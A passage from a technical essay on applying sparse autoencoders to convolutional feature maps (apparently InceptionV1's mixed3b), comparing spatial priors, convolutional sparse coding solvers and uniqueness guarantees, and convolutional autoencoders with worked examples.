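plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. It is low when a token's code resembles that of its own predecessor more than those of the predecessors in other pairs. Training on shuffled pairs also keeps most of the variety of a shuffled batch.

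They tested the method on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was barely worse, with 75% of the variance explained for Gemma compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Simple classifiers trained on the codes were much better than those trained on ordinary SAE codes at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They were about equally good at identifying parts of speech.

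Bhalla and colleagues also measured smoothness as a latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the underlying activation, so lower values are smoother. For Gemma, the high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding latents of an SAE with the same split but no contrastive loss. All latents together scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The contrastive loss therefore seems to have moved slowly varying information into the high-level latents without making the code as a whole smoother.

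In a further test on Pythia, they replaced the contrastive loss with the plain squared difference used in the two-position example. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions, and the high-level latents became less smooth. Anyone who adds a coupling penalty to an SAE for feature maps should probably also try a contrastive version.

For images, one could pair neighbouring positions and contrast them with positions from other photographs. However, latents for a photograph's overall colour or lighting could then lower the loss without representing anything about objects. A result on text suggests the same risk. When Bhalla and colleagues paired tokens up to about 25 steps apart, the codes became more useful for identifying the question and less useful for identifying grammar. Including other positions from the same image among the contrasts might reduce this risk.

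### From image patches to convolutional positions

All three studies used transformers, so their results are weak evidence about mixed3b. By the last layer of DINOv2, many layers of attention have mixed information from the whole image into every patch, and many of the layer's features describe entire objects or surfaces. In mixed3b, each position depends only on a 91-pixel window, and features such as curves occupy thin strips of the grid.

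A circle's outline curves in a different direction at each point, so neighbouring positions along it should activate different curve latents. A penalty that couples neighbouring positions would blur these latents' activations together and spread them off the outline onto the background. Textures such as fur or grass fill areas more evenly, so latents that detect them should benefit more. For a Spatial-SAE trained on mixed3b, the best share of smooth latents might therefore be much lower than for DINOv2, and it might rise in deeper layers.

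### The case for leaving the loss alone

A factorised prior assumes independence before the data are seen, but the codes also depend on the data. The code at each position depends only on the vector there, and neighbouring vectors resemble each other, so their codes usually do too. With a ReLU encoder, if two vectors are a distance $\delta$ apart, the activation of a latent differs by at most $\delta$ times the length of its encoder weight vector. The factorisation used by Collins and colleagues also ignored adjacency, and its connected heat maps are an early example of this similarity. Temporal SAEs and BatchTopK have equal smoothness scores, which also suggests that ordinary codes are already about as smooth overall as those of Temporal SAEs.

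The prior matters most where the evidence is weak. In the two-position example, coupling made no difference on an evenly covered object and changed the result mainly at the position with strength 0.4. A channel vector at mixed3b has 480 numbers, often enough to determine whether a strong latent is present, but the evidence is not always that clear. With 16 latents, the ordinary TopK SAE for DINOv2 left 30% of the variance unexplained, and with thousands of atoms to choose from, small margins probably decide many selections. TopK also lacks the limit that ReLU provides, since a tiny change in the vector can make it replace one latent with another.

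Ignoring dependence between positions does not necessarily distort the dictionary atoms. Statisticians often fit a model to correlated data by summing the log-likelihoods of single observations, a method called composite likelihood. If the model is right for each observation on its own, the estimates still converge to the true values, although they need more data. This guarantee doesn't transfer fully to SAEs, which pick one code per vector instead of averaging over all possible codes, but it suggests that the independence assumption may harm the code maps more than the dictionary.

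If so, it might be enough to train an ordinary SAE on shuffled positions and then smooth each latent's code map, choosing the strength separately for each latent. Curve latents would need little or no smoothing, and texture latents could have more. An SAE with a spatial prior should have to beat this simpler baseline to justify its higher reconstruction error.

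## Convolutional sparse coding

The spatial priors above link the codes of neighbouring positions, but each atom still covers a single position. Convolutional sparse coding (CSC) instead keeps the simple penalty and lets each atom cover several positions. The method comes from signal processing, where the signal is usually a photograph or recording, but the same equations work for a feature map.

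### The model and its objective

CSC describes a whole signal as a sum of small kernels, each placed at a few locations with some strength. For a feature map $x$ with $C$ channels, a kernel $d_l$ might have 3×3×$C$ numbers. Its coefficient map $z_l$ holds one number per position, the strength of the kernel placed there. Channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is then

$$x_{i,j,c} \approx \sum_l \sum_{u,v} d^{(l)}_{u,v,c}\; z^{(l)}_{i-u,\,j-v},$$

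or $x \approx \sum_l d_l * z_l$ for short, where $*$ stands for convolution. With 1×1 kernels, the sum over $u$ and $v$ has only one term, which leaves the decoder of a flattened SAE.

Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg (2017), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, give the usual objective for a set of training signals $x_n$:

$$\min_{\{d_l\},\{z_{n,l}\}}\; \frac12\sum_n \Big\lVert x_n - \sum_l d_l * z_{n,l}\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{n,l}\lVert z_{n,l}\rVert_1 \quad\text{with } \lVert d_l\rVert = 1 .$$

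The first term is the squared reconstruction error over complete signals. A 3×3 kernel placed at one location changes the reconstruction at nine positions, so this term does not split into separate problems for each position. The second term sums the absolute values of all coefficients, as in an L1 SAE, but here the coefficients may be negative. The kernels have unit Euclidean norm for the same reason as the atoms of an L1 SAE. The factor ½ is a convention, but it changes the scale of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty lowers an isolated coefficient from 5 to 4, whereas the earlier formula gave 4.5.

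The penalty still has one term per coefficient, so the prior treats locations as independent, just as in a flattened SAE. Only the spatial extent of the kernels links neighbouring positions. CSC also doesn't provide more independent data than flattening does.

### A shift-invariant dictionary with equivariant coefficients

The full dictionary contains every kernel at every location. With 3,840 kernels on the 28×28 grid of mixed3b, it has about 3.0 million atoms, as many as the whole-map SAE discussed earlier. But the 784 copies of each kernel share their weights, so with 3×3 kernels the dictionary has only 16.6 million weights.

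This dictionary is shift-invariant as a set. If the edges of the grid wrap around, moving every atom one position to the right gives the same set of atoms, with each atom becoming its neighbour.

The coefficients are equivariant. Write $T_s$ for a shift by $s$ positions. Convolution commutes with shifts, so

$$\sum_l d_l * (T_s z_l) = T_s\Big(\sum_l d_l * z_l\Big).$$

The shifted coefficient maps therefore reconstruct the shifted signal with the same error and the same penalty. If a signal has only one best code, the best code of the shifted signal is that code moved by $s$. If several codes tie for best, a solver might return a code for the shifted signal that isn't the original code moved by $s$. This can't happen with a flattened SAE, because its encoder computes the code directly instead of searching for it. Both methods have the limits described earlier for shifts smaller than the grid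 step and positions near the border.

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) compares two kinds of SAE on a handwritten digit that moves across the image. An SAE that encoded the whole image as one vector activated different latents as the digit moved, while an SAE with a convolutional decoder kept mostly the same kernels active and shifted their coefficients with the digit.

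### Counting shifted copies

Suppose a one-dimensional signal is zero except for the motif (1, 3, 2), and a sparse coder looks at it through windows of length 3. The signal (0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0) then gives five windows:

| Window starts at | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2) |
| 4 | (3, 2, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 0, 0) |

None of these is a multiple of another, so a patch dictionary needs five atoms to represent each window with a single atom. Three atoms could span all five windows, but then some windows would need two or three active atoms. CSC needs one kernel, (1, 3, 2), and one coefficient. Non-overlapping windows would reduce the number of active atoms but not the dictionary's size, because the motif still appears in all five alignments over many signals.

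A motif of length $L$ appears in windows of length $w$ at $L+w-1$ different alignments, or $(L+w-1)^2$ for a square motif and window on a two-dimensional grid. A channel vector is a window with $w=1$, so a pattern that covers 3×3 positions appears as up to nine different channel vectors. In 3×3 blocks, the same pattern would appear in 25 alignments. The table gives the resulting requirements at mixed3b.

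| Method | Atoms for the pattern | Weights for these atoms | Active coefficients per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened SAE | up to 9 | up to 4,320 | up to 9 |
| SAE on all overlapping 3×3 blocks | up to 25 | up to 108,000 | up to 25 |
| CSC with 3×3 kernels | 1 | 4,320 | 1 |

A 3×3 kernel has as many weights as nine channel-space atoms, so CSC saves no memory compared with a flattened SAE. But CSC makes the code shorter and records how the nine vectors are arranged in space. The kernel matches only one arrangement, while the flattened SAE's sparsity penalty is the same for all of them.

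Patterns like this should be common in convolutional networks. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a small mark in the image affects the vectors at many positions, and it appears in a different part of each position's window. If the channels respond differently to these offsets, a flattened SAE may learn several latents for the same mark.

The count of nine is an upper limit, though. If all nine positions hold the same vector, or multiples of it, one channel-space atom is enough. Single-position atoms can also be shared between patterns. A horizontal and a vertical edge atom could contribute to corners, crosses and T-junctions, while CSC would either learn a kernel for each of these or build them from smaller kernels. If another object hides half of a pattern, a flattened SAE leaves out the atoms for the hidden positions, whereas a 3×3 kernel still predicts all nine positions, so CSC needs extra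 coefficients to correct the error.

### From patches to whole images

Researchers first encountered the problem of shifted copies in photographs. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) credit Olshausen and Field (1996, 1997) with moving from designed dictionaries, such as wavelets, to dictionaries learned from image patches. Researchers used patches because they could not learn an unstructured dictionary for an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

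Lewicki and Sejnowski proposed a shift-invariant version of sparse coding for time-varying signals at the end of the 1990s. According to Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg, the idea was called translation-invariant sparse representations, and interest in it revived after *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) applied it to images.

Many existing methods pooled edge responses over an area, which destroys information about crossings, parallel lines and symmetry. Zeiler and colleagues wanted features beyond simple edges, so they decomposed images into sparse coefficient maps and built a hierarchy of such decompositions. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) describes how each layer pools the coefficient maps of the layer below and takes the result as its input. Edges in the first layer combine into line segments and eventually into recurring parts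 of objects. From the second layer on, the input is a grid with many channels, much like the output of a convolutional layer. This is a precedent for applying convolutional sparse coding to feature maps, although those maps were sparse codes and not the activations of a trained classifier.

In the same year, Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, examined the effect of applying filters trained on separate patches across a whole image. The codes were highly redundant because overlapping patches encoded the same content independently. Training a convolutional model on large image windows reduced the redundancy. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also report that patch training rarely produced anything but oriented edge detectors, while convolutional training also produced centre-surround filters and detectors for corners,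 crosses and gratings. A likely reason is that a patch dictionary uses many of its atoms on shifted versions of the same edge.

The result only partly applies to flattened SAEs. Overlapping patches repeat the same pixels, but each activation in a feature map belongs to just one channel vector, so a flattened SAE doesn't encode any activation twice. Its redundancy comes from the network, which has already used the same pixels to compute the channel vectors at several positions.

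### Finding the coefficients

Learning alternates between solving for the coefficients with the kernels fixed and improving the kernels with the coefficients fixed. Each step is simpler than optimizing both together. Solving for the coefficients is also a convex problem, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum during that step.

The simplest solver for the coefficients is iterative shrinkage (ISTA). Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are all the shifted kernels, so that $Dz$ is the reconstruction. ISTA repeats

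$$z \leftarrow S_{\lambda/c}\Big(z + \frac1c\, D^\top (x - Dz)\Big), \qquad S_\tau(a) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\tau,\,0).$$

Each iteration subtracts the current reconstruction from the signal, correlates the residual with every kernel at every location, and adds $1/c$ times the result to the coefficients. The function $S$ then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/c$, setting those with magnitude at most $\lambda/c$ to exactly zero.

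Pereg, Cohen and Vassiliou (2021), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding Fast Approximation with Application to Seismic Reflectivity Estimation*, explain why this works. Each round adds a term to the objective that is zero at the current code and positive elsewhere. The term is chosen so that the coefficients no longer interact and $S$ gives the exact minimum for each one. Because the added term is never negative, the original objective cannot rise between rounds. The constant $c$ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$.

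For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean norm 1, and the signal (0, 3, 4, 0) contains it once, with strength 5. Comparing the kernel with the signal at the three locations where it fits gives 2.4, 5 and 2.4, so a single round of comparisons suggests three placements when there is only one. With $\lambda=1$ and $c=2$, ISTA proceeds as follows.

| Round | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
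|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.66 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.06 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 3.36 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.62 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 4 | 0 |

As the middle coefficient grows, it explains more of the signal and leaves less for its neighbours. After five rounds the neighbours are zero, and the middle coefficient approaches 4, the true strength minus the shrinkage of 1. Positions in a flattened SAE do not compete in this way.

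Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, used a solver in which active coefficients directly suppress similar ones. They learned 128 kernels of 16×16 pixels, applied with a stride of four pixels, from 1,000 graphics such as line graphs and bar charts. On one image patch, 5 of the 128 kernels were active, while every filter of a convolutional autoencoder responded. Kernels for red and blue diagonal lines were active only where such lines occurred, but the autoencoder's filters for the two colours had nearly the same responses. This contrast is weak evidence about modern SAEs, which also have few active latents. A fairer test would compare the two methods with the same number of active coefficients.

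ISTA can take hundreds of iterations. Pereg and colleagues reduce this number by dividing each data point by the energy of the signal around it before applying the threshold, so that strong parts of a signal no longer obscure weak ones. They report good approximations after two to five iterations.

At mixed3b, each ISTA round with 3,840 kernels of 3×3 positions takes about 26 billion multiplications per image, compared with about 1.4 billion for a flattened encoder. A hundred rounds would therefore take about 1,800 times as many multiplications as flattened encoding. Skipping the zeros in $z$ would avoid almost half of these multiplications.

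**ADMM in the Fourier domain.** Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg consider the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) the most effective solver. It keeps two copies of the code, $z$ for fitting the signal and $y$ for sparsity, together with a running total $u$ of their differences. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve $(D^\top D + \rho I)\,z = D^\top x + \rho\,(y-u)$, which fits the signal while keeping $z$ close to $y-u$.
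2. Set $y = S_{\lambda/\rho}(z+u)$, which makes the second copy sparse.
3. Add $z-y$ to $u$, which pushes the two copies together in the next round.

The number $\rho$ controls how strongly the copies are pulled toward each other, and it affects the speed but not the solution. The first step takes by far the most computation, because $D^\top D$ would have 3.0 million rows at mixed3b.

The Fourier transform makes this step manageable. It writes a signal as a sum of waves, and convolution then becomes a separate multiplication for each frequency. The huge system splits into one small system per frequency, with one unknown per kernel. For a signal with a single channel, the matrix of each small system is $\rho I + aa^{H}$, where the vector $a$ holds one Fourier value per kernel and $a^{H}$ is its conjugate transpose. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the solution directly:

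$$(\rho I + aa^{H})^{-1}b = \frac1\rho\Big(b - a\,\frac{a^{H}b}{\rho + a^{H}a}\Big).$$

Its cost grows in proportion to the number of kernels, whereas general methods for solving linear systems scale with the cube.

A feature map has many channels, so this shortcut does not apply in its simplest form. Mixed3b would require solving a 480×480 system at each of the 784 frequencies. But the matrices depend only on the kernels, so a program can prepare them once and reuse them for every image until the kernels change. The Fourier transform also treats the grid as if its edges wrapped around, but padding the feature map can correct this.

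### Updating the kernels

With the coefficients fixed, the reconstruction is linear in the kernels, so fitting them is a least-squares problem in which each kernel must be zero outside its window and have norm 1. A common approach fits the kernels without these constraints, sets everything outside the window to zero, rescales the rest to norm 1, and repeats until the unconstrained and constrained kernels agree.

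Updating the kernels is harder than finding the coefficients. Each image has its own coefficients, so the solver can find them separately for each image, but all images share the kernels. Each small system in the Fourier domain therefore contains one rank-one term per training image instead of a single one. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg compare several remedies. One is to solve the systems approximately with an iterative method. Another is to apply the Sherman–Morrison formula once per image, but the computation grows with the square of the number of images. A third is to tile the training images into one large image, which leaves a single rank-one term for single-channel signals, so the formula is applied only once.

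They also advise on how to alternate between the two steps. ADMM has two copies of each variable, and most earlier programs passed on the copy that fits the data. Passing on the copy that satisfies the constraints is more stable, converges faster, and removes the need for several rounds of one step before switching to the other. The joint problem is still not convex, so different starting kernels can lead to different dictionaries.

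None of these batch methods could handle the 1.28 million images of ImageNet at once. Online methods instead update the kernels after each image or small group of images. *An Efficient Approximate Method for Online Convolutional Dictionary Learning* (2023) reports that, for dictionaries of 64 kernels, its method trains substantially faster than other online methods and reaches comparable objective values. Its kernels looked smoother and less crisp than those of a batch method. A dictionary for mixed3b would have 60 times as many kernels, each with hundreds of channels, so these results give only a rough idea of whether the method would scale.

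### When only one sparse code fits

In the earlier two-channel example, two different codes reconstructed the same vector. Overlapping kernels add more ways for this to happen, and if several equally sparse codes fit, we can't tell which kernels are present.

Classical theory guarantees that a signal has at most one very sparse code. Let $\mu$ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-norm atoms. If a code has fewer than $\frac12(1+1/\mu)$ nonzero coefficients, every other code for the same signal has more. This guarantee is nearly useless for a convolutional dictionary because the limit applies to the entire signal. With $\mu=0.1$, it covers codes with at most five nonzero coefficients, whether the signal has a hundred samples or a million.

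Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, replace the total by a local count. A kernel of width $n$ can overlap a given window of width $n$ from $2n-1$ locations. They call the coefficients of all kernels at these locations a stripe. If every stripe has fewer than

$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)$$

nonzero coefficients, no other code has stripes that are at least as sparse. The coherence $\mu$ here covers shifted copies of the same kernel as well as different kernels. The total number of coefficients can now grow with the signal.

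The proof uses the fact that non-overlapping atoms have an inner product of zero. Suppose two codes for the same signal both satisfied the condition at $\mu=0.1$, with at most five nonzero coefficients per stripe. Their difference would then reconstruct zero and have at most ten nonzero coefficients per stripe. Each atom in the difference overlaps at most nine others, with inner products of at most 0.1, which add up to at most 0.9. This is less than the atom's inner product of 1 with itself, so the atoms are linearly independent by Gershgorin's theorem. Every coefficient of the difference must therefore be zero, which makes the two codes identical.

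The bound is 5.5 for $\mu=0.1$, which allows five coefficients per stripe, and 1.06 for $\mu=0.9$, which allows one. With 3×3 kernels, a stripe covers 5×5 positions, so five coefficients per stripe would allow about 156 in total on the 28×28 grid if the edges wrap around.

Under the same condition, two standard methods are guaranteed to find the code when there is no noise. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time. Papyan and colleagues tested both on signals of length 640, built from two kernels of width 64 whose coherence they had reduced to 0.09. The theory guarantees success up to six coefficients per stripe. Both methods kept working well past that limit, and they call the bound far from tight, as expected of a worst-case analysis. They also derive a sharper condition that weights each coefficient by the greatest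 similarity at its shift, so kernels that barely overlap matter less.

For dictionaries as large as those of SAEs, the guarantee is out of reach. Papyan and colleagues cite a lower limit for the coherence of single-channel dictionaries. The same argument for $m$ kernels with $C$ channels gives

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m/C-1}{mS-1}},$$

where $S$ is the number of locations in a stripe. With 3,840 kernels of 3×3 positions and 480 channels, $\mu$ is at least 0.0085, so even a perfect dictionary has guarantees for at most 59 coefficients per 25 positions, or 2.4 per position. For a flattened SAE, $S=1$ and the limit is 12 per position. Bozoukov's SAEs used 32 latents per position in similar layers. The comparison somewhat understates what CSC could do, because one of its coefficients can replace up to nine latents. But in both cases, whether a code is correct has to be tested by experiment, for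 instance on artificial feature maps with known kernels.

### Smooth kernels and their shifted copies

Natural images consist largely of smooth areas, so a sparse code needs smooth kernels. But a smooth kernel closely resembles its shifted copies, which raises the dictionary's coherence. Simon and Elad (2019), in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images*, regard this conflict as the main reason CSC represents natural images poorly.

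A constant kernel of width 10 shares nine of its ten samples with the copy one step away, so $\mu$ is at least 0.9 and the theory allows only one coefficient per stripe of 19 locations. Neighbouring copies must then start at least 19 samples apart, and because each covers only ten, this leaves gaps of at least nine samples. A code that satisfies the condition therefore can't represent a plain grey area.

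The L1 penalty doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. With the kernel (1, 1, 1), two placements of strength 1, three steps apart, exactly reconstruct a constant signal of six ones on a circle. So do six placements of strength 1/3, one at every location. The coefficients of both the sparse code and the dense one add up to 2, so the penalty is the same. The sparse code also has three versions, depending on where the first placement starts. When codes tie like this, the code a solver returns doesn't necessarily shift with the signal.

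Simon and Elad point out that the successful uses of CSC avoid the problem. Methods for merging images or increasing their resolution first separate the smooth part and use CSC only for the remaining detail, where the kernels look like small wave patterns. These methods also assume noise-free images. When CSC is used to remove noise, the many similar atoms let it fit the noise as well, and it does much worse than older patch-based methods.

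High coherence does less harm when the true coefficients are far apart. In seismic surveys, a smooth pulse travels into the ground and reflects off the boundaries between rock layers. The dictionary consists of shifted copies of this pulse, so its coherence is very high. Pereg and colleagues still found at least 70% of the reflections in the first round of their method, and their theory assumes a minimum distance between reflections.

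On feature maps, a kernel's smoothness depends on all channels. A 3×3 kernel with the same channel vector at every position shares six of its nine positions with the copy next to it, so their inner product is 0.67 and the bound again allows only one coefficient per stripe. If the vectors at the nine positions point in different directions, as they might around a corner or the end of a line, a shifted copy can be almost perpendicular to the original. The correlation between neighbouring positions suggests that many patterns in feature maps are smooth.

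A flattened SAE handles these uniform patterns without difficulty, because one atom represents the pattern at every position and has no shifted copies to compete with. CSC helps most with patterns whose channel vector changes from position to position. A dictionary could contain both kinds of atom, 1×1 for textures and 3×3 for arrangements. This resembles removing the smooth part of a photograph before applying CSC, though a 1×1 atom could still compete with a uniform 3×3 kernel for the same texture.

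### Strided and averaged codes

Simon and Elad reduce the coherence by placing kernels only at every $q$-th location, where $q$ is the stride, so that copies of a smooth kernel overlap less. To avoid favouring certain locations, they compute a separate code for each of the $q^2$ possible starting points of this coarser grid and average the resulting images.

They also give a statistical reason for averaging. Solving the CSC objective yields roughly the most probable code, but the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all plausible codes, weighted by probability. Computing that average exactly is infeasible, so the $q^2$ codes serve as a small sample. If the stride equals the kernel width, the placements within each code no longer overlap, and the procedure becomes the older patch method, which cleans all patches independently and averages them where they overlap.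 This explains how a method that ignores dependence between patches could do better than CSC.

In their first experiment, Simon and Elad added noise to twelve standard test images and removed it using fixed, wave-like kernels of 11×11 pixels. The table gives the quality of the results in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels means the squared error is about half as large.

| Method | Moderate noise ($\sigma=25$) | Strong noise ($\sigma=50$) |
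|---|---|---|
| CSC, stride 1 | 25.78 | 21.49 |
| CSC, stride 4 | 27.72 | 23.83 |
| CSC, stride 7 | 28.64 | 25.05 |
| CSC, stride 10 | 28.88 | 25.56 |
| Patch averaging | 28.73 | 25.32 |

Quality rose with every increase in stride, and a stride of 10 narrowly beat patch averaging. Because so little overlap remains at that stride, most of the gain over ordinary CSC must come from lower coherence and averaging, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

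The differences were much smaller with trained kernels. On a different set of images with moderate noise, a network with 175 learned kernels that imitates 12 rounds of ISTA reached 28.74 decibels at stride 1, 29.11 at strides 7 and 8, and 28.90 at stride 11. With about 64,000 parameters, it came close to two leading denoising networks that had roughly 486,000 and 556,000. Training for the task thus seems to remove much of the disadvantage of closely overlapping kernels, although these kernels were trained to produce clean images, not a unique code.

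Both parts of the remedy have drawbacks for interpretation. Averaging over many codes gives a better image, but the averaged code is dense, so it no longer indicates that a particular kernel is present at a particular place. Using a single strided code keeps the sparsity but brings back shifted copies. With stride 2, a 3×3 pattern on a feature map can start at four different offsets from the allowed locations. The dictionary may then need four versions of the pattern, each in a 4×4 window, whereas ordinary CSC needs one 3×3 kernel.

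## Convolutional autoencoders as an alternative for network activations

CSC finds each image's code by a slow iterative search. A convolutional SAE keeps the extended kernels but computes the code in a single pass. Researchers have trained such autoencoders on images for over a decade, but hardly ever on the feature maps of a network they wanted to interpret.

### Encoding, selection and reconstruction

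Each atom $d^{(l)}$ is now a kernel that covers $s \times s$ positions and all $C$ channels, and each latent also has an encoder kernel $e^{(l)}$ of the same size. The encoder compares its kernels with the feature map at every position:

$$a_{i,j,l} = b_l + \sum_{u,v,c} e^{(l)}_{u,v,c}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c} .$$

A selection rule sets most of these values to zero, which leaves the code map $z$. The decoder then reconstructs the feature map as in CSC, by adding up scaled copies of the atoms, plus a constant for each channel.

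With $s=1$, the convolutional autoencoder is the flattened SAE. A 3×3 model is equivalent to a flattened one when the outer eight positions of every kernel are zero, so with the same number of latents and active coefficients, its best possible reconstruction is at least as good.

With kernels larger than 1×1, it is harder for an encoder to find the correct activations in a single pass. In the earlier example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) occurs once in the signal (0, 3, 4, 0), with strength 5. An encoder with the same weights responds with 2.4, 5 and 2.4 at three neighbouring locations. Keeping all three activations gives the reconstruction (1.44, 4.92, 5.44, 1.92), which is much larger than the signal. Keeping only the largest gives an exact reconstruction. But if the signal also contains a distant second copy of the kernel with strength 2, keeping the two largest activations selects one of the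 false 2.4s and misses the second copy.

A wider encoder can fix this. With weights of −20/9, 5/3 and 0 on the previous, current and next positions, its response is exactly 5 at the right location and is not positive anywhere else, and it also finds the weak copy. However, its response two positions further on is −8.9, so it would miss another copy of equal strength that starts directly after the first. Encoders with several layers can handle more of these cases, but they make it harder to tell what a latent responds to.

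### Kernels that only copy

Sparsity matters more than kernel shape in convolutional autoencoders. Makhzani and Frey (2014) report in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* that a convolutional autoencoder without any sparsity constraint learns useless delta functions, which are kernels with a single nonzero weight. Such a kernel copies the input into a code map, and the decoder copies it back.

Randomly removing inputs and activations during training did not stop a convolutional autoencoder from learning to copy its input. Makhzani and Frey trained one with 16 kernels on photographs of house numbers, dropping 20% of the input and half of the code. It learned 16 delta functions, each of which copies the image, so if half the copies are dropped, the others still contain the whole image.

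At mixed3b, 480 delta kernels would reproduce the feature map perfectly. Each would copy one channel, and the ReLU would leave the values unchanged because the activations are never negative. The "latents" would be the original channels, including the polysemantic ones.

Limiting a convolutional autoencoder to 32 active latents per position, as in a TopK SAE, prevents it from copying all the channels but does little to favor one extended kernel over several local ones. TopK keeps 32 latents active at every position regardless, so describing a 3×3 pattern with one coefficient instead of nine doesn't reduce the total number of active coefficients. If the limit applied to the whole image, the other eight coefficients could describe something else.

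### The winner-take-all rules

Makhzani and Frey impose sparsity with two rules. The spatial rule keeps only the largest activation in each code map and sets the others to zero. Gradients flow only through these largest activations, so each kernel has to be useful when placed just once. A delta function placed once reproduces only one pixel, so copying the input is a poor strategy.

Under the spatial rule alone, every kernel is active in every image. The lifetime rule therefore compares each kernel's winners across a batch and keeps only the largest few percent. In a batch of 100 images, each kernel has 100 winners. If the rule keeps 5% of them, each kernel is active in five images, so with 128 kernels an image has 6.4 active coefficients on average. Every kernel still receives a gradient from every batch, which prevents dead latents.

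Without the lifetime rule, the kernels trained on handwritten digits were small, local strokes. A moderate lifetime rule gave rarer and more useful shapes. When the rule was too strict, the kernels became too specific to divide digits into parts. After training, Makhzani and Frey turned both rules off and used the ordinary ReLU outputs for classification, so their classification results do not measure the sparse codes.

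The results offer some evidence on shifted copies. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using 64 convolutional kernels reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for 64 filters that a k-means method learned from separate patches. With 256 of each, the gap shrank to 2.1 percentage points. The patch method reached 79.6% with 4,000 filters. One explanation is that patch methods waste filters on shifted copies, which matters less when there are many filters. On house numbers, though, the patch method reached 90.6%, compared with 88.5% for a single convolutional layer.

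Makhzani and Frey mention 1×1 patches as the extreme case in which patch training captures nothing relevant. This objection is fair for pixels, which contain at most three colour values, but it is much weaker at mixed3b, where a single position has 480 numbers that summarise a 91-pixel window.

For feature maps, both rules would need to be looser. Keeping one winner per code map gives 3,840 active coefficients per image at mixed3b, or 4.9 per position, and a lifetime rate of 5% reduces this to 192 per image. Bozoukov's TopK setting would give 25,088. A latent for grass should be active at many positions at once, so keeping several winners per map would work better. The lifetime rule also makes every latent active equally often. A feature that occurs in one image out of 1,000 is absent from 90% of batches of 100, but the rule still keeps its latent active somewhere in each batch, which would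 push the latent to represent other patterns.

### The cost at mixed3b

With 3,840 latents, going from 1×1 to 3×3 kernels raises the number of decoder weights from 1.84 million to 16.6 million. If the decoder multiplies every coefficient, including the zeros, the number of multiplications per image also grows ninefold, from 1.4 billion to 13.0 billion.

A 3×3 decoder that skips the zeros needs only 108 million multiplications for 25,088 active coefficients. The encoder can't save work this way because it must compute all the values before it can select any. It needs 13.0 billion multiplications, about 14 times the computation required to run InceptionV1 up to mixed3b.

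A convolutional SAE also cannot train on isolated positions. To reconstruct one position with 3×3 kernels, it needs the codes at nine positions, which depend on the channel vectors at 25 positions. Small crops are a compromise between isolated positions and whole feature maps. A 7×7 crop gives 25 complete codes and nine complete reconstructions. Training on whole feature maps loses a smaller share of positions at the edges, but it fills each batch with correlated positions from few images.

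Dense training on a whole feature map takes about 78 billion multiplications, roughly 260 times as many as training a flattened SAE on 27 positions. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion multiplications per second would still finish a pass over ImageNet in just over half an hour, not counting the time to run the network itself, so compute alone is a poor reason to leave the method untested.

### Concept sparsity and domain sparsity

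Tolooshams and colleagues provide the most detailed recent study of SAEs with spatial kernels. They compare an SAE that encodes a whole image or patch as one vector, a convolutional SAE, and a version that stores its kernels as Fourier coefficients. The Fourier decoder is still a sum of convolutions, but its kernels can extend over the entire image. The number of frequencies (called modes) it keeps limits how fine the kernels' detail can be.

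The sparsity rule has two stages. Concept sparsity keeps the $k$ latents whose complete maps have the largest norm $\lVert a_l\rVert$. Domain sparsity then keeps the largest $s$ entries in each of those maps (here $s$ is a number of positions, not the kernel width), so an image has at most $k \cdot s$ active coefficients. Unlike the winner-take-all rules, this rule lets a latent occur several times in an image and does not require all latents to be equally common.

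For the moving-digit test, they placed handwritten digits on a 48×48 canvas and moved them in a straight line over 20 frames. The SAEs had 1,000 latents and encoded each frame separately. They measured the overlap between the sets of the $k$ strongest latents in consecutive frames, which is 1 if the sets are identical. The overlap stayed close to 1 for the Fourier SAE, while the vector SAE's strongest latents kept changing.

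Shared weights explain most of this result, since they make the code shift with the digit. A flattened SAE also uses the same weights at every position, so it would do equally well on a feature map that shifts by whole positions. The test shows the disadvantage of encoding a whole image as one vector, but it can't show whether 3×3 kernels are better than 1×1 kernels.

Tolooshams and colleagues also tested whether the Fourier SAE could recover ten known kernels from artificial signals. The similarity between learned and true kernels was 0.82 to 0.94 when a kernel-length stretch of signal contained less than one active coefficient on average, but fell to 0.56 when it contained nearly five. With 32 active coefficients per position, a 3×3 window at mixed3b would contain 288. The artificial signals had only one channel, and kernels are much easier to tell apart with 480, but a convolutional SAE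 would probably still need far fewer active coefficients per position than a flattened one to learn meaningful kernels.

### Comparisons at unequal budgets

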